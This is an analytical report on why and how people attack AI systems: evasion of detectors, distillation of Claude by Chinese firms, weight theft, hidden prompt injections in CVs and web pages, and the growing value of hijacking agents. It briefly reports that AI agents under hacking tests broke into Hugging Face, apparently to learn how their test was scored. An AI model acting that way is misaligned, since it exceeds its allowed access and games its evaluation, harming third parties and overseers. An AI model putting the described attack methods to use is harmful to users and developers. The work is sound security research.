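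An attacker can search for weaknesses methodically without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever version the detector rates least malicious, and repeat. This takes more attempts than following a gradient, but it doesn't require calculus or a copy of the model. The finding that real attackers don't compute gradients therefore mainly describes their methods. The same phishing logs show that they do attack machine-learning systems, with some success.

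### What an attack costs in practice

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, or inputs, the attacker sends to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues showed why this can mislead, using a 2021 contest in which entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

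| Final place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Mostly automated, probably with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries and the fourth team's used by far the most, but the order may be almost reversed for human effort. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates the time they worked, but their method depended on detailed knowledge of how web pages are built. A criminal who pays for skilled labour and can send queries almost free would probably copy the fourth team.

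That choice would be harder against a live service that limits or monitors queries. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and this is where the kind of model that researchers usually attack is mainly used.

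A spammer has to get past all four layers, and typically can't tell which one stopped a post. Facebook may block the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. It may also respond differently to the same post on different occasions. A spammer could therefore spend months working to fool the content model, succeed, and still fail because the account looked fake.

Academic studies have mostly left out the money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20 per cent of the papers reported experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27 per cent did not mention economics at all. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

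### Easier routes to the same goal

Even attackers who are able to attack a model may have other ways to get the same result. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made this point in a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. Many existing attacks already got malware past detectors, so he asked of adversarial examples, "why prioritize this one?" In his view, finding the altered input was easy compared with engineering a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark.

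Some published attacks require so much access that an attacker who had it would no longer need the attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines one against a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra requests to disguise an improper one for a patient's file. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and the hospital's full access log, which averages 82,498 requests a week. Even the partial-knowledge version assumes the attacker knows about 30 per cent of those requests, or nearly 25,000 a week.

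Eykholt and colleagues roughly estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day could observe perhaps 140 requests in a week. Someone in the hospital's IT department might have the other requests, but an IT employee who is willing to help the attacker can bypass the detector entirely.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives similar examples. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Malware writers can hide their code with off-the-shelf "packing" tools without studying the detector. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware, which already pays.

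Raff and colleagues extend the argument to copying a model. They ask why a rival would not build its own, since a copy takes time and money and will at best equal the original. This was a reasonable guess about many companies, but Anthropic's complaint about mass copying of Claude suggests that it no longer holds for the most advanced language models.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access. Only 4.1 per cent said outsiders could both see the model and send it inputs, which the most powerful evasion attacks require. Another 34.6 per cent said outsiders could send inputs but not see the model.

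The number of queries that systems allowed also differed from what researchers tend to assume. Most studies of evasion without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents reported allowing a number in that range. Far more allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, but also that all six types of attack they studied were possible against some real systems. Their survey provides little evidence about whether anyone carries out these attacks.

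### When is a more robust model worth buying?

Raff and colleagues argue that attacks are rare and that most companies do not need robust models, meaning models trained to resist hostile inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A company that uses a robust model accepts both drawbacks even if no one ever attacks it.

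They start from a standard formula for risk:

Risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of its consequences

To compare an ordinary model with a robust one, let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and z the accuracy that a company gives up by making it robust. A fraction p of all inputs are hostile. A normal error costs c_n and an error on a hostile input costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every hostile input fools the ordinary model, while the robust one handles hostile inputs as well as any others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

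c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of errors with the ordinary model, and the right side is the cost with the robust one. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

z = c_a·p·A / [c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p]

This solution comes from the equation before the paper's simplified one, which lacks a factor of z in one term. When both kinds of error cost the same, the solution reduces to z = A·p, which Raff and colleagues also use. A model that is 95 per cent accurate and receives 1 per cent hostile inputs can give up 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If making it robust would push its accuracy below 94.05 per cent, the company should keep the ordinary model.

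Hostile and normal errors often differ in cost. Raff and colleagues note that a bank that mistakenly lends to an honest customer may get its money back, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If a hostile error costs 100 times as much as a normal one, the tolerable loss rises from 0.95 to about 48 percentage points. The company would then do better with a robust model that was right only half the time. The table gives the tolerable loss for a 95 per cent accurate model under other assumptions.

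| Hostile share of inputs | Equal error costs | Hostile error costs 10 times as much | Hostile error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

The tolerable loss changes by a factor of about 5,000 from one corner of the table to the other. It also depends on how often attacks work. If only a third of hostile inputs fooled the ordinary model, the tolerable loss in the equal-cost example would fall from 0.95 to about 0.28 points. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, so their assumption that every attack works favours the robust model.

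A robust model also costs more to train. If the extra cost is D per prediction and all errors cost the same, the robust model saves money only when an error costs more than D/(A·p − z). Suppose a company spends an extra $100,000 on a robust model that loses half a percentage point of accuracy and will make 10 million predictions, so the extra cost is one cent per prediction. In the example with 1 per cent hostile inputs, an error then has to cost more than $2.22. If the model makes only 100,000 predictions, an error has to cost more than $222.

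The calculation is useful to a company that has measured these quantities. Raff and colleagues suggest auditing a random sample of predictions to set an upper bound on p. The calculation can't be used to decide whether to expect attacks, because the attack rate is one of its inputs. That rate may also change once attackers discover that a model is easy to fool.

### Which attacks did they consider realistic?

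Raff and colleagues estimated how likely an average company is to face each kind of attack, depending on what the attacker knows. Their inversion category includes both model extraction and attempts to recover training data.

| Attack | Attacker can only send inputs or data | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (near zero) | Unrealistic (near zero) | Impractical (near zero) |
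| Inversion and model theft | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (near zero) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (near zero) |

"Solvable" means companies have good defences other than a robust model, such as adding random noise to answers to protect personal data. "Impractical" means the attacker would need an unreasonable amount of information.

Raff and colleagues based the entries on the scenarios and what they call "our judgment", not on counts of attacks. Some look too low, such as the near-zero estimate for poisoning by outsiders, given the attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay. Both systems were unusual in learning from whatever the public sent them, so the estimate may still be fair for a company that controls its training data.

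To check their view against events, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that other people had presented as real-world attacks.

| Case | What happened | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text taken from the product's list of trusted software made malware look harmless | A robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could obtain and study the product |
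| Translation service | Researchers copied its ability in one pair of languages | Copying every pair would take more than 5,000 repetitions, so a rival would build its own |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Basic security failed first |
| Hat with a printed sticker | Researchers hid the wearer from face recognition | The sticker attracts attention, and it worked much less well on other models |
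| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter and used it to find emails that got through | Other parts of the system still worked |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks, and took $77 million | The office should have used stronger proof of identity |
| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied | Google suffered little visible harm |
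| Voice-recognition system | Researchers played a sound that made it accept the wrong speaker | The attack needed a known room and distance, and the system could accept only registered phones |

Three of these were academic experiments. Three more were weaknesses that outsiders found and reported, with no confirmed malicious use. Only the tax fraud and the disputed copying by Bing involved people pursuing their own gain. This supports the claim that researchers call too many cases "real-world".

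But the tax fraud was also very profitable. Raff and colleagues are probably right that a cryptographic key issued in person would have stopped it more cheaply than a better face-recognition model. That is advice about the remedy, though, and the fraudsters had still found that the AI system was the easiest way to get the money.

### How far does the evidence reach?

Raff and colleagues left out cases in which people attacked a model entirely by hand, including Tay. That makes sense for a paper about robust models, which deals with attacks that use algorithms to find a model's errors. But anyone using the paper to judge whether people attack AI systems will miss the easiest attacks, which are the most likely on economic grounds. Apruzzese and colleagues did count manual attacks and found them in a single month of one company's logs.

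A lack of reports is also weak evidence of a lack of attacks. Victims may not notice that an attacker caused a model's mistake, and companies have little reason to disclose the attacks they do notice. The AI Incident Database counts reports, so it might record the more than 80,000 attempts on ID.me's face checks as one incident, or miss them. A search for two terms will also miss any report that describes an attack in ordinary words. Still, security companies would very likely have noticed if attacks had come anywhere near Gartner's 30 per cent.

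The largest doubt is whether findings about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", apply to agents. Apruzzese and colleagues finished their paper in December 2022. Raff and colleagues' argument and equations date from 2023, and none of their eight cases involves an agent. A successful attack on an agent may be worth more, because a hijacked agent can send a file or a payment, whereas evading a classifier usually gets one bad item past a check.

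Agents are also much easier to attack than classifiers. An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, without gradients, a copy of the model or technical training. An email assistant is supposed to read its user's email, so the attacker doesn't have to break in first. Such an attack is more like blurring a logo than like the methods in most of the 88 papers. The finding that attackers prefer low-effort guesses is therefore a reason to expect prompt injection, though it was a reason to doubt the attacks researchers were studying in 2022.

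The argument that attackers have easier routes is less affected by the shift to agents, because a fake login page still works on people who use agents. An agent may also have several layers of protection around it, as Facebook's spam filter does.

Raff and colleagues themselves expect this to change. They write that if a company improves its ordinary security but neglects its models, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in. They already recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They advise everyone else to consider them in their long-term planning.

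### Why a quiet period can end suddenly

The work-averse model explains why a weakness can go unused for years, but it does not predict that attackers will take it up gradually. The main obstacle is the initial effort and expense of developing a new method. Once somebody has developed one and shared or sold it, the next attacker can use it with far less of both. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own tools and mostly draw on a common pool, so adding one cheap tool to the pool can change what many of them do.

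Attackers normally had no reason to exploit a second flaw in the same software version, but they did so with Internet Explorer 7, where they could make the second exploit by copying and editing the first. In the model, the reason to wait disappears as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, so an attacker may use one even if it reaches few new victims. People who paste a ready-made prompt injection into a new web page are in much the same position.

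When an attack costs little to copy, attackers could suddenly start reusing it, but the low cost doesn't determine when they will. They also need a reason to prefer the new method, such as better returns or the failure of an old one. If fake login pages still bring in enough money, many criminals may not bother with AI agents even when a working attack is free to copy.

When attackers do switch, they should mostly use the same few methods and keep using them for as long as they work. In ordinary software, Allodi and colleagues suggest that a defender facing mass attackers can often block the one exploit in circulation and leave the other flaws in that version for later. The same approach could work for an AI system if developing a new attack took a lot of effort. But if an attacker can bypass the block by rewording a sentence, the second attack takes almost as little effort as copying the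 first, and the defender gains much less time.

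## Who has reason to attack AI systems?

Whether attackers adopt a new method depends partly on who they are. A thief attacks an AI system to get money, while a job applicant does it to get an interview, and they have very different things to lose.

### Criminals

Criminals can make a lot of money by fooling an AI system, as the fraudsters who took $77 million from the Chinese tax office did. But many seem less interested in the model than in the computers and passwords around it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to a public software library in late 2022, with the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. The fake package sent its maker usernames, network addresses and files from the home directories of developers who installed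 it. The paper also reports that more than 100 models containing malicious code were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such models were still appearing there a year later.

These two cases don't support Smith and Ingram's view that attackers are moving from conventional goals, such as getting deeper into a network, to manipulating what AI systems produce. The attackers ran code and collected data, which is what they would have wanted from any other software company. It is also unclear who they were or whether they made any money.

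Attacking an AI tool can help criminals reach money kept elsewhere, as it did for the thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Usually, though, criminals who get into an AI system still have to find a way to profit from it, and they have easier targets.

Access to Claude sells readily in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially. Grey-market resellers supply it, and they don't need money mules because their customers pay them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with requests from AI laboratories mixed in with those of unrelated customers.

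### Rival developers

The laboratories among those customers want to copy a stronger model's abilities. A laboratory can do this by writing thousands of questions that exercise a particular skill, collecting the stronger model's answers, throwing out the bad ones and training its own model on the rest. It can also use the stronger model in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts at a task and so needs something to judge them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek was using Claude in this way.

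Copiers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained a model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. That model scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. This shows that full reasoning is worth more to a copier than a summary, but we can't tell how much copying achieves overall without the score before training.

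In 2023, Raff and colleagues called model theft "problematically unrealistic" and argued that a rival could easily build its own model instead. Their example was OpenAI's GPT language model. By their account, OpenAI licensed it exclusively to Microsoft for $1 billion, but volunteers reproduced much of its ability and released the result for free about a year later.

American laboratories' disclosures in 2026 suggest that several Chinese companies tried to copy their models. In February, OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude using 16 million interactions.

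| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent and using tools |

Anthropic then told US senators that Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in three months.

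The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the February total, but developers have found uses for far smaller collections. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

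The clearest sign of motive is that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during the campaign. A company that only wanted programming help might also have upgraded quickly, but Anthropic described the questions in all three campaigns as highly repetitive and concentrated on a few skills valuable for training. Anthropic also traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

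In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, distillation was the core of these companies' development and saved them a lot of time and money.

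Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and a longer period. Still, the mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on their account of who copied what.

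### How the accused replied

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the agencies' accusation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry did respond. It spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It had responded similarly when Americans accused Moonshot of copying their models to build Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that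 Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

The denial is hard to accept because Chinese researchers have described distilling American models in their own papers. Alibaba's researchers, for example, wrote in 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller models. The argument that everyone distils is stronger, and Reuters noted that distillation is not illegal, but this is no defence against the charge about fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic is right, the companies hid their identities to get answers it had refused to sell them, which makes the campaigns attacks.

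### Was copying worth it?

Outsiders can't tell how much the companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, since it used its February announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

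Recent events offer some evidence, because copying has become harder. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, according to early evidence, new safeguards had cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The next month, Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

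That explanation comes from a single anonymous source. Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, the same month by building on one it already had. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Copying seems to have helped these companies, but they also needed chips and engineers.

The Chinese companies appear to have used answers from American models to help train their own, combining copying and building, which Raff and colleagues had treated as alternatives. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A developer short of chips can buy an answer once and train on it many times.

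The principle that a copy can at best equal the original also applies less when a company copies several models. According to the agencies, Moonshot drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so it could try to combine their strengths.

A company that copies a rival's models can make money even if it never catches up. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated Raff and colleagues' point, saying that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". By then, Kimi K3 was already gaining ground in the US, where some people saw Chinese models as a cheaper alternative.

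Raff and colleagues were writing about the average company, and they may still be right about it. A shop's model for predicting umbrella sales, for example, is cheap to build and of little use to anyone else.

### States

A government may want a rival's model for the same reasons as a company, and it has the resources to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Once the weights are stolen, the laboratory can't cut off the thief's access to the model, as it can with a copier by closing their accounts.

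In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explain the incentive to steal a model's weights. An advanced model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and research to create, and the weights are the result. Someone who steals them can run the model for a small fraction of what it cost to make. They described 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority. They imagined that an operation at the highest level might have a budget of up to $1 billion, and thought laboratories could not yet defend against one.

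Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states have a reason to sabotage rivals' AI projects. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone may suffer if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, perhaps by hacking it or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argued that it would discourage states from racing for dominance.

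The argument depends on leaders believing that superintelligence is both close and decisive. A government that expects AI to bring gradual economic growth has little reason to risk a war over it. Even a worried government has to find out how far its rival has got, which is difficult when much of the evidence is inside a data centre. Sabotage may delay the rival by only a few weeks if its laboratory has backups elsewhere. A state that can steal its rival's models might prefer to let the rival keep paying for the research.

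The theory is also hard to test against events. A year with little sabotage could mean that deterrence works, or that no government takes superintelligence seriously enough to act.

Intelligence services have a more ordinary reason to attack AI systems, which is to gather information. People tell chatbots about their work and their private lives, and companies let agents read internal files. A spy who gained access to those chats or agents could learn a lot about a chosen target, whether or not superintelligence is ever built.

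There is much less public evidence of what states have done. The US agencies accused Chinese companies of collecting answers, and wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not accuse the Chinese state of stealing weights. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation in its policy documents but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

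A US case came closer to the theft of a model. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and computer systems that Google uses for AI, rather than its model weights.

### Sellers, applicants and site owners

Some people attack AI systems for much smaller advantages. A job applicant can hide an instruction in their CV for the employer's software to recommend them. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that it found hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. Some of this text may not have been prompt injection, since applicants have also hidden keywords to get past older software.

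An applicant who would probably have been rejected anyway risks very little by adding a sentence, so even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. Sellers have a similar motive to influence what AI assistants recommend, and Google's 2026 search of the web found hidden instructions written for that purpose. A seller has more to lose than an applicant if customers find out, because it has a reputation to protect.

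Some website owners want AI systems to stay away because the systems copy their work and use up their servers' capacity. These owners hide instructions telling the systems to stop, or feed them useless material, and may well regard this as self-defence.

AI companies have a similar motive when somebody copies their models. The US agencies advised American laboratories to subtly alter the answers their models give suspected copiers, so that the copiers would gain less from them. This is close to poisoning the copiers' training data. Raff and colleagues had also suggested that companies mark their own data so that they could identify anyone who stole and used it.

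### Pranksters and activists

Pranksters only want to make the system misbehave. The people who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist tweets needed no technical skill and had little to fear from the company.

Activists may want to stop a system from working. In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the spread of self-driving taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilised them and took no technical skill.

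Other people have reason to attack AI systems to protect themselves. Comiter compared attacking the AI that authoritarian governments use for surveillance to using Tor or a VPN to hide online activity. Musser and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to decide whether wearing sunglasses to confuse face recognition counts as an attack. Someone who could go to prison if a camera recognised them has a far stronger motive than a prankster, and good reason to keep trying after a failure.

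Comiter also described attackers who want people to stop trusting a system. Someone could make a security camera's software raise the alarm at every stray cat until the guards switched it off, which would suit a burglar as well as a protester.

### Attackers that are not people

Attackers can be AI systems as well as people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how their test was scored. Someone who considered only people's reasons for attacking Hugging Face would have missed this motive.

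### What deters attackers?

Punishment adds another cost to the profit condition. If an attacker has a probability q of suffering a penalty that costs F, the attack pays only if

E{G} − C − qF > 0

Suppose copying a model saves a company $50 million and costs it $5 million. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $450 million before copying loses money on average. Identifying the company doesn't change this unless somebody is able and willing to punish it.

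Anthropic's experience shows that attribution alone can achieve little. It publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 and was confident that it had the right companies, but the campaign it attributes to Alibaba still took place between April and June.

The law is an uncertain deterrent. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, often requires prosecutors to show that someone accessed a computer without permission. Musser and colleagues noted that many attacks on AI may not involve unauthorised access. For example, a person who types a misleading instruction into a public chatbot has permission to use it. Another part of the act covers unauthorised damage, including any impairment of a system or its data, and Musser and colleagues thought that other laws probably already covered malicious attacks. They advised waiting for court rulings before writing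 new laws.

A company that pays for a model's answers and trains on them does not obviously damage anything. It may be breaking a contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' output to build competing models. But an American lab that sued in the US could have trouble collecting from a company whose staff and property are in China.

The US government could punish such foreign companies by putting them on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. As of October 2026, it had not done this to any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, the US began requiring licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The licence requirement may hurt the companies accused of copying, but it gives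 them little reason to stop if it applies to them whether or not they copy.

The threat of retaliation can protect attackers too. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, so the US has to consider how China might retaliate if it punishes them. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

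Laboratories also have a financial reason to tolerate copying, because copiers are paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing copiers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A laboratory that needs the money more may not look as hard for copiers.

Legal deterrence works best on people and companies that can be identified and have property a court can reach. An American company that stole a competitor's weights could lose its business, and its employees could go to prison. An anonymous thief in a country that won't extradite him risks much less. A job applicant who hides text in a CV is easy to identify, but prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a case over one hidden sentence. If the attacker is an AI agent, the law can act only against the people and companies responsible for it.

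Courts have little power over foreign states, so the main risk for a state that attacks is retaliation. Before retaliating, the victim has to be sure which state was responsible, and then decide whether a stolen model is worth the risk of a wider conflict. The attacker may be counting on the victim to decide that it isn't.

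## How does AI progress change the value of targets and the cost of attacks?

Attackers' motives change slowly, but AI progress can quickly change what they gain from an attack and what it costs them. There is fairly direct evidence that AI agents are becoming more valuable to hijack. Most of the evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper comes from targets other than AI systems.

### What people now let agents do

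On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud, and the user connects it to apps and decides what it may do on its own. Users can also connect ChatGPT to their Apple mail and calendar, and programmers can give OpenAI's coding tools access to their code repositories.

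Dots spread quickly. At first, personal subscribers needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. It also turned them on by default for companies using ChatGPT Enterprise, where they had been off in September. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

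Plus and Pro subscribers in the US can also approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can sign in to websites with logins from a password manager.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched a rival agent called Muse in the US in September. Meta (2026) describes an agent that can read and send email, fill in forms, negotiate for the user and pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more than 10 million people had used Muse by late October (Osmonbekov, 2026). He also said demand was so high that he had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. The 10 million figure doesn't show how many people let Muse send email or buy things, which a thief would want to know.

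Agents are also starting to read more text from strangers. Since September, ChatGPT users have been able to set up tasks that start when something changes in a connected app, such as when a new message arrives in a channel. OpenAI lets only the user text a dot, but it plans to give dots their own email addresses. Users will be able to copy a dot into an email conversation, where it could read what other people write.

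### How much of this authority can an attacker use?

An AI agent with access to a user's financial data can't necessarily move the user's money. When OpenAI announced a personal-finance feature for ChatGPT in May 2026, it said the feature could view balances, transactions and debts but could not make transactions or see full account numbers, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. An attacker who hijacked the feature might learn which users were worth stealing from, but would need another way to take their money.

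Meta also limits what Muse can do alone. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it can use passwords without seeing them. Link generates a card number that works only once. A separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. If these protections work as Meta describes, an attacker who manipulates Muse must also get past Sentinel and often the user, and gains little by stealing a card number.

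Asking users for approval may protect them less than it seems to. Someone who has asked for headphones will probably approve buying them, and may not notice that the agent has picked a fake shop. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It would then lose a fee whenever a user abandoned a purchase at the approval step, which would give it a reason to ask for approval less often.

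Agents have become more valuable to thieves, but by less than their permissions suggest. Spies may have gained more, since many agents can read a mailbox without asking the user each time.

### What tailored attacks cost in 2025

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examined how language models might change the economics for criminals who want money. They used a simple equation for the value of an attack:

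value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

This is close to Herley's profit condition, but it uses totals instead of averages, and the profit per exploit already accounts for the cost of monetisation.

The equation explains why criminals prefer popular programs. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier. Once inside, criminals usually do the same thing to every victim, such as encrypting all their files and demanding a ransom, because they don't have time to read a million people's files to find out what each would pay most to protect.

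Carlini and colleagues argued that language models could do this reading and also find easy flaws in programs too obscure for a person to bother with. A criminal can tolerate the models' mistakes. If 10 per cent of attacks fail because a model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10 per cent of the value.

They tried several such tasks with the models of early 2025.

| Task | Result | Cost of running the model |
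|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails from Enron, a failed energy company | More than 600, against just over 300 for an ordinary scanning tool | $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the tool |
| Look for secrets in the mail of 150 Enron employees | One extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars |
| Find flaws in 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users | 19 real flaws, three of them serious | $270 |
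| Find private financial documents among a million images from the web | 12 images | About $10,000, at one cent per image |
| Send $500 from a logged-in account on a bank's website | The model worked through the whole process | $3 |

Most of these attacks would have lost money. Reading the Enron mail for secrets cost tens of dollars per employee and turned up one person to blackmail. The image search cost more than $800 for each useful document.

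Attacking the browser extensions came closer to being profitable. The model's fees were $90 for each serious flaw, so an attacker would have to make at least nine cents from each of 1,000 users to recover them. But the $270 in fees doesn't include the time the researchers spent checking 54 reported flaws by hand, 35 of which weren't real. They judged the attack unlikely to be profitable, noting that companies with millions of users offered an average reward of only $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw. That comparison is loose, because a criminal may earn more or less from a flaw than a company would pay to learn about it.

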